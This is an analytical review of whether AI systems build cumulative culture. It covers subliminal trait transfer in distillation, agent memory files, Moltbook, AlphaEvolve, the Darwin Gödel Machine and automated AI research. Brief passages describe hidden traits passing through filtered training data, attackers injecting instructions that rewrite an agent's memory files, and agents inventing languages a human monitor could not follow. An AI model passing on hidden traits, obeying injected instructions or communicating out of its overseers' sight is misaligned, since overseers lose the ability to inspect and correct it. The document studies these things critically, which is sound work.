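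Nief and colleagues think the effect is fragile. They trained their students with a common shortcut called LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. For a table of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, an addition of "rank" 8 has 64,000 adjustable numbers instead of 16 million. A liking for cats passed on best at rank 8 and a liking for eagles at rank 64, and both disappeared when the experimenters trained all the weights. The effect also depended on what the student was told. The student that mentioned wolves in 97.9% of answers had been told, in training and in the test, that it was ChatGPT. When the test left this out, the figure was 13%.

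Calling the whole phenomenon an artifact goes too far, though. Cloud and colleagues found strong, consistent transfer in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI doesn't reveal how its training service works. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) demonstrates the effect on seven new tasks. It also offers a way to look for an unknown trait by training several copies of a model on different sets of the teacher's output and finding what the changes in their weights have in common.

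Researchers also disagree about whether hidden traits pass only between related models. An August survey, *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), says they don't pass between models with different origins. In October, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reported transfer between models that differed in initial weights, training text, size and design. Part of that study gave student models the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which convey far more than a list of numbers does. This may explain some of the disagreement.

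In cultural evolution, people who copy a tool may also copy its useless features, but they can see those features and select against them. A developer who reads a student model's training data and removes everything objectionable can still pass on a trait that is never mentioned in the data. Testing the student's behaviour is a better safeguard than filtering the text, provided the developer thinks of the right test. According to the August survey, it is still unknown whether such traits persist through several rounds of distillation.

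### What a model keeps from its own work

A language model's weights normally stay fixed after training, which is why, as Kulveit noted, it doesn't remember a new idea from one conversation to the next. But it can draw on its context window, the text it can take into account at one time, which includes the current conversation. While text is in that window, the Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights holds about 320 kilobytes of working data for each token, roughly 35 million times as much as its weights can store per token of training text.

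Developers have good reasons not to update a model's weights after every conversation. One set of weights serves many people, so a secret or a falsehood from one user could reach all the others. Further training can also weaken skills the model already has, and each changed model would need new safety tests.

Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's work on self-driving cars, connected this gap to culture in October 2025. He agreed only in part with Pope's argument that AI training already retains what each generation of animals used to lose. Models inherit human culture, he said, but have no culture of their own. He said the simplest version would be a large notebook that a model edits for itself as it works, and he asked why one model couldn't write a book for others to read. He also blamed the limits of the models of the time, which he compared to gifted children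 with perfect memories who could produce convincing material without really knowing what they were doing.

*Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026) describes OpenClaw, a program launched in November 2025 that runs a language model as an agent and keeps the agent's memory in ordinary text files. One file wakes the agent on a schedule, another describes its character, and a third, MEMORY.md, holds a condensed history that the agent often edits itself. The program loads these files each time the agent starts. Any language model can read them, so an agent can keep its memories when its model is replaced.

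This is a real change, but it is closer to keeping a diary than to learning a skill. The files take up space in the context window, so the longer they get, the less room the agent has for its task, and condensing them loses detail. An attacker who gets an agent to read a malicious instruction may also get it to rewrite its files.

Lewis found agents discussing how to tell whether a memory was genuine. Some proposed a method from Islamic scholarship, in which a saying attributed to the Prophet comes with the names of everyone who passed it on, so a reader can judge each link in the chain. The agents' problem arose from the way they were built, but they took the solution from human writing.

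## Groups of language-model agents: does their knowledge accumulate

An OpenClaw agent's memories are ordinary text files, so one agent could leave notes for a second, which could correct them and leave them for a third. This is close to Karpathy's idea of a model writing a book for other models. Since 2024, researchers have studied groups of language models in games, in chains and on a public website. Their results give some idea of whether such notes would improve as they pass from one agent to the next.

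### Two comparisons

To show cumulative culture in the strict sense, a group must pass two tests. The first is that later agents outperform earlier ones because of what the earlier ones passed on. A rising score isn't enough to show this, since a developer may have installed a better model in the meantime. The right control is a new agent that runs the same model and inherits nothing.

In the second comparison, the group must outperform one agent that uses the same total computation. If six agents make 200 attempts each, the lone agent should make 1,200. It should also keep notes, because otherwise the comparison would measure the value of memory rather than the value of working in a group.

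The cost of a group includes the cost of communication. Suppose each of *n* agents writes *w* tokens in a round and reads everything the others write. Together they write *n* × *w* tokens and read

*n* × (*n* − 1) × *w*.

Six agents therefore read 30*w* tokens for every 6*w* they write, and 100 agents read 9,900*w* for every 100*w*. Six agents working in pairs read only 6*w*. Reading a token is cheaper than writing one, but a large group in which every agent reads everything the others write spends much of its budget on reading, which a lone agent can spend on more attempts.

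### Passing a text along a chain

The simplest experiment resembles the children's game of telephone. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) gave a language model a human-written text, such as a scientific abstract, and one of three instructions: rephrase it without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it, or continue it. They gave the output to a fresh copy of the same model with the same instruction, and repeated this for 50 steps. They ran five chains for each combination of six models, three instructions and 20 starting texts, for a total of 1,800.

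At each step, the researchers measured how toxic (rude or disrespectful), positive, difficult and long the text was. Toxicity quickly fell almost to zero. Positivity changed little when the models only rephrased the text, and more when they had greater freedom. GPT-3.5 and the smaller Llama 3 tended to shorten texts, while GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral lengthened them.

Perez and colleagues describe these changes with a concept from research on human culture. An attractor is a form towards which repeated copying pulls a text, more or less wherever it starts. To locate one, they fitted a straight line to the results for each property:

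value after 50 steps = *I* + *s* × starting value.

If *s* is between −1 and 1, repeating the process moves the value toward an attractor at *I* ÷ (1 − *s*), and the strength of the pull is 1 − *s*. For example, if positivity is measured from −1 to 1, and *I* is 0.4 and *s* is 0.2, the attractor is at 0.5. A gloomy text that starts at −0.5 reaches 0.3 after one chain and 0.46 after a second.

By this measure, every combination of property, model and instruction had an attractor. Attraction was strongest for toxicity, and stronger when models continued a text than when they rephrased it. But a single line is sometimes a crude summary. For example, the positivity of Llama 3's texts ended up in two separate clusters, and one attractor can't represent both.

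The chains also showed that a model's first answer can be a poor predictor of later output. When the models took inspiration from a text, Mistral-7B's output was less toxic than that of the smaller Llama 3 model after one step, but much more toxic after nine.

This is cultural evolution without accumulation. The models changed the texts they received, but they passed on every text, good or bad, and there was no skill to improve. Copies of one language model also tend to err in the same direction, and a longer chain mostly brings the text closer to what that model usually writes. In Henrich's model, by contrast, a few copying errors turn out to be improvements.

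However, models can copy accurately. In *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models* (2024), a story passed through 50 agents changed in bursts, and between bursts the agents passed it on unaltered. This preliminary finding suggests that poor copying isn't the main obstacle to accumulating knowledge. The chains had no process for keeping improvements.

### Discovering new items together

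*Collective Innovation in Groups of Large Language Models* (Nisioti, Risi and colleagues, 2024) used a task in which agents could make progress, the game Little Alchemy 2. A player starts with air, earth, fire and water and combines items to make new ones, such as steam from fire and water, up to a total of 720. Some items require the results of separate lines of discovery. Wool, for example, requires both scissors and a sheep. Derex and Boyd's game about an imaginary virus had the same structure on a much smaller scale.

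Nisioti and colleagues first tested language models individually. When the task was to make a particular item in a single step, GPT-3.5 succeeded within six attempts 90% of the time, while random choice succeeded about half the time. GPT-3.5's success rate fell to 50% when the researchers replaced the items' names with meaningless strings of letters, so much of its skill came from what it had learned about real objects. This knowledge didn't help it explore, since it did about as well as random choice when given 200 attempts to discover as much as possible. The best player was a simple program that, unlike the language models, could look up which items had the most uses.

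They then put GPT-3.5 agents into groups of six. In one arrangement, each agent saw all the combinations the other five had tried. In the other, the agents worked in three pairs, and occasionally an agent joined another pair for 50 steps. The agents were slow to copy. An item that a neighbour had made could go unused for a long time, and the backlog of unused items grew during the game. Agents in the fully connected groups were even slower to copy, possibly because their prompts were longer.

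With this imperfect copying, groups with changing pairs and fully connected groups did equally well. Nisioti and colleagues therefore imposed perfect copying, so that anything one agent made immediately appeared in its neighbours' inventories. The groups with changing pairs then discovered more than the fully connected ones.

Partly connected groups did best, as they had among Derex and Boyd's students, but only after the experimenters had added the copying. Partial connection gave the same advantage to groups of random players and to groups of the program that looked up uses. The advantage therefore probably comes more from the game's branching structure than from anything particular to language models.

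Nisioti and colleagues also report that the groups with changing pairs outperformed a lone model, but this doesn't settle the second comparison. If each of the six agents had the same 200 attempts as the lone one, the group had 1,200 in all, and the researchers report no lone agent with that many. An agent that explores about as well as chance would find more items by playing longer. GPT-3.5 is also a very old model, and current ones may copy and explore much better.

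*Discovering Adaptive Transmission Programs for Collective Innovation* (2026) uses the same game to study rules for who shares what with whom. Each rule is a program that responds to the state of the group. A group's score is the number of items that at least one member has discovered. This is a sensible way to compare sharing rules, but a high score alone wouldn't show that the agents had learned from one another, because adding players could raise the score even if they never communicated.

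### Moltbook

Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. Agents can post, comment and vote, and more than 150,000 registered within three days. Posts soon appeared that announced a religion called Crustafarianism, declared humanity obsolete or discussed a secret language. Elon Musk took the site as a sign that the singularity was beginning.

If agents were developing a culture there, being a member should have changed them. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, looked for such changes. They converted each post into a list of numbers representing its meaning, so that posts on similar subjects have similar numbers, and then made three checks.

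- They took ten consecutive posts by one agent and compared the three with the most votes to the three with the fewest. The agent's next ten posts moved no closer to the popular ones than they would have if the votes had been random.
- They compared 20 posts that an agent wrote before commenting on someone else's post with 20 it wrote afterwards. On average, its writing came no closer to the post it had commented on.
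- They compared the first and second halves of each agent's output. The differences were modest, had no common direction and didn't bring agents closer to the site's average. The most active agents changed least.

The site as a whole didn't settle into shared habits either. Its average subject matter became stable within days, but individual posts remained varied and new phrases kept replacing old ones. Different agents were influential on different days. When Li and colleagues posted questions about which users or posts had been important, the agents that replied disagreed and often relied on made-up references.

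These checks measure what agents write about and how they word it, so they would miss an agent that learned a better way to repair software from a post but kept writing about the same subjects. The finding about votes is also open to dispute, since *The Moltbook Files* (2026) reports evidence that agents shift their content towards patterns that win upvotes. But an agent that learns what is popular hasn't necessarily learned anything useful, so neither result is evidence that knowledge accumulates.

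### How much of Moltbook came from people

Ning Li (2026) argues in *The Moltbook Illusion* that people were behind most of what made Moltbook famous. Researchers at the security company Wiz had found in the site's unprotected database that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the 1.5 million agents it claimed to have. The news site 404 Media found that a person could post as any agent.

To estimate how often people intervened, Li used the timing of posts. OpenClaw agents wake on a schedule, every four hours or more on Moltbook, so an agent left to itself should post fairly regularly, while a person may prompt it at any moment. For each agent, Li calculated

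irregularity = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap.

An agent with gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours between posts scores 0.18. One with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours has the same average gap but scores 1.30. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Li counted as autonomous, and 54.8% scored above 1, which Li counted as human-influenced.

Li then traced six widely noticed themes back to the first agents that posted about them. None began with a clearly autonomous agent. Claims of consciousness, Crustafarianism and the promotion of cryptocurrency all started with agents that posted irregularly. The habit of writing about "my human" came from the site's own instructions. The origin of the secret language was unclear, and the origin of the anti-human manifestos was also unclear at first. After a security breach took the site offline for 44 hours,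 agents needed new credentials, and the manifestos fell from 0.43% of posts to 0.06%. Li takes this drop as a sign that the manifestos had depended on people.

The percentages are less certain than the general conclusion. An agent that wakes every four hours and posts a random half of the time scores about 0.71, so Li's method wouldn't classify it as autonomous even though nobody is prompting it. The shutdown could also distort the scores. An agent with 19 gaps of exactly four hours and one of 44 hours scores 1.45, which would put it among the human-influenced agents unless the calculation left out the long gap.

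Li relies on the shutdown to validate the method but gives two conflicting accounts of what happened afterwards. In one, human-influenced agents came back first and made up 87.7% of those posting in the first six hours. In the other, regular agents resumed before people returned. Li also had no sample of posts known to be autonomous and left out the 82% of agents with fewer than five posts.

The open database and the origins of the famous themes are reason enough not to treat Crustafarianism as a religion that machines invented. But some of the activity was probably the agents' own. Lewis examined 290,251 posts and 1.8 million comments from the site's first twelve days and describes three agents whose records, she argues, rule out a person writing their posts.

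Even without human interference, the site was a poor place for knowledge to build up. In Li's data, about 94% of comments replied directly to a post instead of continuing a conversation. When one agent commented on another's post, the other reciprocated about 1% of the time, compared with 20% to 30% in human networks. Four accounts, which seem to have belonged to a coordinated operation, wrote about a third of the comments Li collected from the early period. Three quarters of the agents that Li first classified as autonomous posted nothing more in the days that followed.

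### When a group counts as a society

Many reports called Moltbook a society of agents. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) sets four conditions for using the word "society" and illustrates each with a system that fails it.

| Condition | What it requires | A system that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Individual objectives | Members can pursue their own aims even against the group's | A planner, a programmer and a reviewer that exist only to produce one piece of software |
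| Rules and governance | Shared rules on what members may do, and consequences for breaking them | Agents that meet on the open internet with no common rules |
| Autonomy | Members make most of their own decisions | Trading programs that follow a fixed strategy |
| Scale and complexity | Many members influence one another over time | Two or three agents haggling over a price |

Lee and colleagues think no existing system meets all four conditions. Moltbook clearly has the scale, but its public records don't show how far agents made their own decisions or had stable aims of their own.

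None of these conditions requires members to learn from one another, so they aren't a test for culture. The software team in the table could get better with every project by keeping a library of solved problems, while a real society of agents might repeat the same mistakes for years. Lee and colleagues expect agents with separate aims to contribute more varied ideas, and variety matters a great deal in Henrich's formula. Their expectation is plausible, but they haven't tested it.

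### What a newcomer can learn

Moltbook agents had little reason to adapt, because votes didn't change their weights and nothing forced them to take notice of other agents. Experiments that give an agent a reason to learn from a group have had better results.

In *NormGym* (2026), a model has to work out a group's unstated rules, such as which door is forbidden, from how the other agents behave. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol learned some of these rules perfectly. To test whether it was just imitating the other agents, the researchers took eight such rules and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every step. The model did as well as before on most of the rules, so imitation generally can't explain its success. It did worse on the two rules about forbidden doors. For one of them, it mistook the pauses for evidence of a rule about queueing and right of way.

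*GlossoGen* (2026) describes something closer to cumulative culture. Different groups of agents developed different new languages, and newcomers learned some that they couldn't have constructed alone. The bees and chimpanzees similarly learned puzzle-box solutions that they couldn't have worked out alone. The agents also developed languages that a human monitor couldn't follow, although the experiment didn't reward them for hiding anything.

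These newcomers benefited from what others passed on, which is an important part of the first comparison, but the comparison also requires later languages to be better than earlier ones. *GlossoGen* makes the more modest claim that current models have the ingredients for cumulative cultural evolution, which is a fair reading of a successful handover.

### Shared skills and memories

An agent's weights usually stay fixed while it works, so *TerraLingua* argues that a group can only become lastingly more capable through changes in its surroundings, such as documents and tools that outlast the agents that made them. Agents also have to pass these things on accurately. *TerraLingua* deliberately sets no outside standard of success for the artifacts its agents make. This leaves room for unexpected results, but without some standard nobody can tell whether later artifacts are better than earlier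 ones.

OpenClaw agents already share skills, which are files of instructions for doing a task. Moltbook's skill file contained instructions for using the site and suggested topics for posts, such as something the agent had helped its human with that day. Before the shutdown, 17.2% of posts referred to "my human". One file can thus influence thousands of agents at once, but the people running the site wrote this one, and the agents that followed it didn't improve it.

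Some agents did discuss how to manage such files. Lewis found that they wanted to apply the method they had borrowed from Islamic scholarship to new skills as well as memories. They also used the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same one once all its planks have been replaced, to describe how an agent continues from one activation to the next. These are new uses for old human ideas, but nobody has shown that agents with access to them work any better.

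*The Ratchet Effect in Silico* describes a memory shared by different models. The models propose solutions to reasoning problems, and a solution enters the memory only if all the other models accept it and it also does well in a comparison of quality. Each model is then trained on the accepted solutions. On four sets of reasoning problems, mixed groups of models made cumulative gains, which depended on both the checking and the training.

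Requiring checkers to agree unanimously could reduce the number of wrong answers a group accepts. Suppose each of four checkers accepts a wrong answer 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all four will accept it only 0.16% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the figure is still 20%, and the three extra checkers add work without catching any more errors. Unanimity also leads the group to reject some right answers, about a third of them if each checker independently accepts a right answer 90% of the time.

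This arrangement has variation, selection and accurate storage, and its scores rise, so it is a better candidate for cumulative culture than anything on Moltbook. But a single model can also improve by practising on problems, as DeepSeek's R1-Zero did. Measuring the group's contribution would require comparing it with one model that writes as many solutions, checks each as many times and trains on those that pass, using the same total compute. If the mixed group still scored higher, the most likely reason would be that different models catch different mistakes.

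## AI agents doing AI research

Most groups of language models have worked on puzzles researchers set for them. AI research matters more, because anything a group adds to it could make the next group better at research. A single system might improve itself this way, as Yudkowsky expected. Or people, programs and machines might improve AI together, with each language model as one contributor among many, which would fit Chollet's claim that civilisation, rather than any single system, improves itself.

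Cutting an AI system off from outside contributors would help to show whether it is improving itself or depends on a wider group. A developer could give the system a fixed stock of chips and no access to staff, other companies or new publications. If it kept producing better successors as fast as before, it would be improving itself. If progress slowed, and picked up again once people or other systems rejoined, it would depend on the wider group. No leading laboratory is known to have tried this, but researchers have disabled parts of two smaller systems to see how much each part contributes.

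### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses language models to improve computer programs. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a loop that works as follows.

1. A person writes a starting program, which can be very crude, and marks the parts that may change. The person also supplies a second program that scores any candidate.
2. AlphaEvolve picks a parent from its store of earlier programs, along with a few others for inspiration, and puts them and their scores into a prompt.
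3. A language model proposes changes to particular lines of the parent. A small, fast model makes many proposals, and a larger one makes fewer but better ones.
4. The scoring program runs the new version, usually on easy tests first so that failures cost little.
5. The new program goes into the store with its score. The store favours good programs but also keeps varied ones, partly by dividing them among semi-separate "islands".

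*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) likens this loop to natural selection. Copies of a program are exact, so there is no transmission loss. The changes are far from random, since the language model was trained on much human code and is given the scores of earlier versions. The islands keep lines of work apart, much as the separate pairs did in Derex and Boyd's experiment with students.

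AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying matrices, the grids of numbers whose multiplication takes up most of a neural network's computing time. Multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices in the ordinary way takes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 multiplications of single numbers. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it twice reduces the total for 4-by-4 matrices to 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that needs 48 and, like Strassen's, can be applied repeatedly to multiply larger matrices. For 1,024-by-1,024 matrices, five rounds of the new method need about 90% as many multiplications as Strassen's, since (48/49)⁵ ≈ 0.90. On more than 50 other mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%.

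It also found a better way to assign jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's total computing power. Another discovery made an important program for training Google's Gemini models run 23% faster, which cut their training time by 1%. Since Gemini models propose AlphaEvolve's changes, AI slightly sped up its own development. If a 23% speedup cut training time by only 1%, the program must have accounted for about 5% of that time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than 5%. Novikov and colleagues call such gains moderate and say that the feedback takes months to reach the next version of AlphaEvolve.

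In a test of whether evolution mattered, the system gave the language model the same starting program every time instead of the best programs so far. It did clearly worse with the same computing budget. Building on earlier work therefore improved the results, but a single agent that kept its own best attempts could do that too, so the test doesn't show that the task needed a population.

People still have to supply the problem and the scoring program. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months working out the constraints and scoring rules needed to guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Other groups have built on the idea behind AlphaEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that matches or beats AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. This supports Hanson's expectation that useful discoveries leak to competitors.

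### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Unlike AlphaEvolve, which works on programs that people give it, the Darwin Gödel Machine works on its own code. Its name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with tests.

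The experiment started with one coding agent, a language model with simple tools for running commands and editing files. The model's weights stayed fixed, so the agent could change only the code around the model, which determines its tools, its instructions and how it goes about a task. In each of 80 rounds, the system picked an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. That agent studied records of its own test results, proposed a new feature and added it to its code to produce a new agent. The new agent joined the archive if it could still edit programs.

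Zhang and colleagues then ran versions of the system with parts missing. The table gives the percentage of programming problems that the best agent solved in each of two sets.

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| Full system | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| No archive; always modifies the latest working agent | 23.0 | 14.0 |
| Always modifies the best agent so far | 39.7 | 30.0 |
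| Starting agent makes all the changes | 39.0 | 28.0 |

Progress almost stopped without the archive, because one bad change handicapped every later agent. Most of the archive's benefit came from making it possible to return to an earlier agent. A version that always returned to the best agent so far recovered about two thirds of the lost improvement, and a single system with a backup copy could do the same. Only the remaining third came from exploring agents that weren't currently the best. However, this exploration produced the agent that scored highest on SWE-bench Verified, two of whose ancestors had scored lower than their parents.

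In the last row, the starting agent made every change, and the system still reached 39% and 28%. Letting agents improve their own ability to make changes therefore added 11 points on one set and 10 on the other.

These gains are probably somewhat inflated. The winning Polyglot agent solved 38.0% of the 50 problems that Zhang and colleagues used to choose it, but only 30.7% of the full set. They also argue that the improvements carry over to other language models. The code that won on SWE-bench Verified raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score there from 19.0% to 59.5%, but the code that won on Polyglot raised the same model's score there only from 35.6% to 36.8%.

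The improvements were modest. For example, agents learned to view part of a file instead of all of it, and to try a problem several times and pick the best attempt. They couldn't retrain the language model or change how parents were chosen from the archive. Later systems relax some of these limits. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which takes into account how well all of an agent's descendants perform. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a system called Hyperagents can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself.

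### What the laboratories report

Leading AI companies have better models and far more computing power than these experiments used, but outsiders can't check most of what they report about their own research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* covers figures Anthropic published in June 2026. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Claude does this work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models for the ratings.

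A large share of the work doesn't translate into an equally large gain in speed. A formula known as Amdahl's law explains why:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*),

where *p* is the share of the work that gets faster and *s* is how many times faster it gets. If the 26% that Claude leads took no time at all and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The true figure could be higher, since Claude also helps with work that people lead. gentic.news reports that in a March poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median estimate was that a model called Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much. But people can easily misjudge their own productivity, and more output doesn't necessarily mean faster progress. Anthropic itself has run into Amdahl's law. According to The Next Web, Claude now writes so much code that human review has become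 the bottleneck.

The Decoder describes three futures that Anthropic considers possible. Progress could stall, AI could make small teams enormously productive while people still set the direction, or AI could build its successors without people. Anthropic thinks it is on the second path. That path is closer to a population improving AI together than to a system improving itself.

OpenAI said in July that its GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, who ran an independent test of AI research agents, point out that the model's 81-page system card doesn't mention this contribution.

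### Agents given a real research question

Scoring programs in AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine scored every attempt, but much AI research has no such program. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how a model that makes predictions from tables could detect that new data differ from its earlier data. The agent had six days for each question, with $3,000 of model use and separate computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed what it produced.

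The agents did all the engineering, including fixing faulty machines and running hundreds of experiments, and wrote two complete papers. The human researchers found the agents' initial ideas similar to their own but rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

The agents gave up on promising ideas too quickly. The one studying personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other discarded six approaches within 14 hours, mostly based on small or artificial tests, and then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. AI reviewers repeatedly found serious faults in the drafts, often the same ones the human authors later identified. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started again, although both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

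Kirgis and colleagues suggest that the agents were better at judging research than at producing it. If so, selection was already working, but the agents weren't producing useful variation. But both papers were bad, so the test can't show whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

They repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's agent software, and it made many of the same mistakes. Before the main runs, they had asked Claude Fable 5 to study records of earlier failures and improve the agents' instructions and tools, much like a round of the Darwin Gödel Machine without an automatic score. Claude made sweeping changes based on single examples, and none seemed to fix the underlying problems.

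Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Some of the project's leaders disclose that they were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close. Anthropic had also deliberately limited Fable 5's ability to do advanced AI research, so the team couldn't properly test the company's strongest model. More capable models have appeared since. The experiment is good evidence about what mid-2026 agents did with an open-ended question, but weaker evidence about the best systems at the end of the year.

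### Whether the loop can sustain itself

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that an explosion isn't guaranteed, because improvements may become harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. It examines when progress would keep accelerating even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing.

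Their basic model follows algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when training a system of a given ability takes half as much computing power. By one measure, it rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. A gain in efficiency affects the search for further gains directly, by making them easier or harder to find. It also makes AI systems more capable, and more capable systems can help with the search. The strength of the whole loop is

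*a* + *b* × *c*.

Here *a* is the direct effect, the percentage change in the yearly gain when efficiency rises by 1%. The indirect effect depends on *c*, how much a 1% rise in efficiency increases AI capability, and *b*, how much a 1% rise in capability increases the yearly gain.

The percentage growth rate keeps rising only if the total is above 1. If the total is 0.8, doubling efficiency makes the yearly gain 1.74 times as large, which is less than double, so the growth rate falls by 13%. If the total is 1.2, the yearly gain becomes 2.3 times as large and the growth rate rises by 15%.

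Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the loop would sustain itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Using engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. If the index rises 15 points a year, productivity grows 3.6-fold a year at 9% per point, compared with eightfold at 15%. By this estimate, AI already contributes a great deal to its own development, but progress would gradually slow without more people or chips.

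Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation is very rough. If engineers overestimate how much AI helps them, the true figure is below 9%. But the effect of each point seems to be growing, so the loop could cross the threshold soon, though perhaps only for narrow tasks such as optimising code. AI's wider usefulness might improve more slowly.

### Bottlenecks, and how far copies could relieve them

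Those who hold the civilisational view can accept that AI will do most of the work in AI research and still expect other constraints to limit the speed of that research. Researchers need data, good judgement about what to try, and computing power for experiments as well as for the final training run. If every new idea takes a fixed amount of computing power to test, ten times as many researchers with the same computers will have more ideas waiting to be tested but will produce no more results.

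The best reply in defence of the individual view is that fast, easily copied AI researchers would end the shortage of skilled labour, and perhaps of good judgement too. According to gentic.news, Anthropic compared its models' choices of the next step in research sessions with people's choices. The best model's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. These are Anthropic's own figures, and choosing the next step is easier than recognising that a whole project has failed, which Kirgis and colleagues' agents didn't manage. Still, the figures give some reason to doubt that judgement will remain a human speciality.

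Copies would do less to relieve the shortage of computing power. They need chips to run on, which leaves fewer for experiments. Copies of one system are also likely to share its blind spots. They could choose experiments more carefully and waste less, and discoveries like AlphaEvolve's can get more out of existing chips. But the 0.7% of Google's computing power that AlphaEvolve recovered is small compared with what new data centres would add. Cunningham and colleagues note that algorithmic progress has so far depended on continued growth in computing power.

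Anthropic considers it unlikely that a shortage of chips or energy will stall AI progress, because it sees no sign of progress flattening. This is weak evidence, since companies were buying more chips throughout the period. Cunningham and colleagues give a better reason for optimism: more capable AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data. This could relieve the shortage, but it depends on customers, investors, chip factories and power stations. Even a laboratory whose researchers were all machines would have to wait for other companies to build the factories and power stations.

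## Whether the unit of machine intelligence is one system or many

A laboratory that runs thousands of copies of one model could count them as thousands of AI researchers or as one. The same question arises within a single model. A reasoning model is a language model that has learned through reinforcement learning to write out its working before answering. This working, called a reasoning trace, often reads like a discussion between people who disagree, and some researchers interpret it as a small society.

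### Dialogue inside a reasoning model

In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) collected traces for 8,262 problems in mathematics, science, logic and other subjects. They compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, with closely related models that hadn't had the same training in reasoning. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, counted four features of conversation in each trace: a question followed by an answer, a change of approach, a clash of views, and a reconciliation of views. Its counts agreed fairly well with a human rater's.

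Controlling for trace length, Kim and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1's traces were 35 percentage points more likely than its counterpart's to contain questions with answers, and 21 points more likely to contain changes of approach. The differences for QwQ-32B were larger. *A closer look at the societies of thought paper*, a detailed commentary, estimates from the published charts that the judge found an average of 2.9 perspectives in a reasoning model's trace and 1.4 in an ordinary model's. In one trace about rewording a sentence, the judge found seven. One proposed bold alternatives, and another objected when these added ideas that weren't in the original.

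To check that the judge could tell speakers apart, Kim and colleagues gave it transcripts of human debates with the names removed. It matched words to the right speaker 82% of the time when there were two speakers and 69% of the time when there were four. But this doesn't show that a reasoning trace has speakers, because a judge told to look for several perspectives might also find them in a diary in which one person weighs a decision.

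Three experiments tested whether dialogue makes models reason better.

1. **Strengthening a conversational pattern.** In a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1, Kim and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity that goes with expressions of surprise such as "Oh!". They strengthened it while the model played Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. (With 25, 30, 3 and 4, a player can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.) The model's success rate rose from 27.1% to 54.8%.
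2. **Rewarding only results.** A small model practised Countdown and earned rewards for correct answers and proper formatting, but none for conversation. Its accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58%, and its traces came to contain more questions and disagreements.
3. **Starting from different examples.** Before practising, copies of the small model studied correct solutions to the same problems, written either as dialogues or as monologues. After 40 steps of practice, the dialogue version solved about 38% of problems and the monologue version 28%. With a second small model, the figures after 150 steps were 40% and about 18%.

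*A closer look* points out that the first experiment can't rule out a common cause, because the pattern might separately improve reasoning and produce dialogue. Also, when Kim and colleagues weakened the pattern, all four features of conversation became rarer, but success fell only from 27.1% to 23.8%. Little of the model's existing skill apparently came from dialogue.

The third experiment is better evidence because its two sets of examples covered the same problems and answers. But the first model's two versions ended up about equally accurate, so dialogue helped it learn faster without clearly raising the accuracy it could reach. Dialogues may also contain more checking and more second attempts than monologues, and these could help however many speakers there seem to be.

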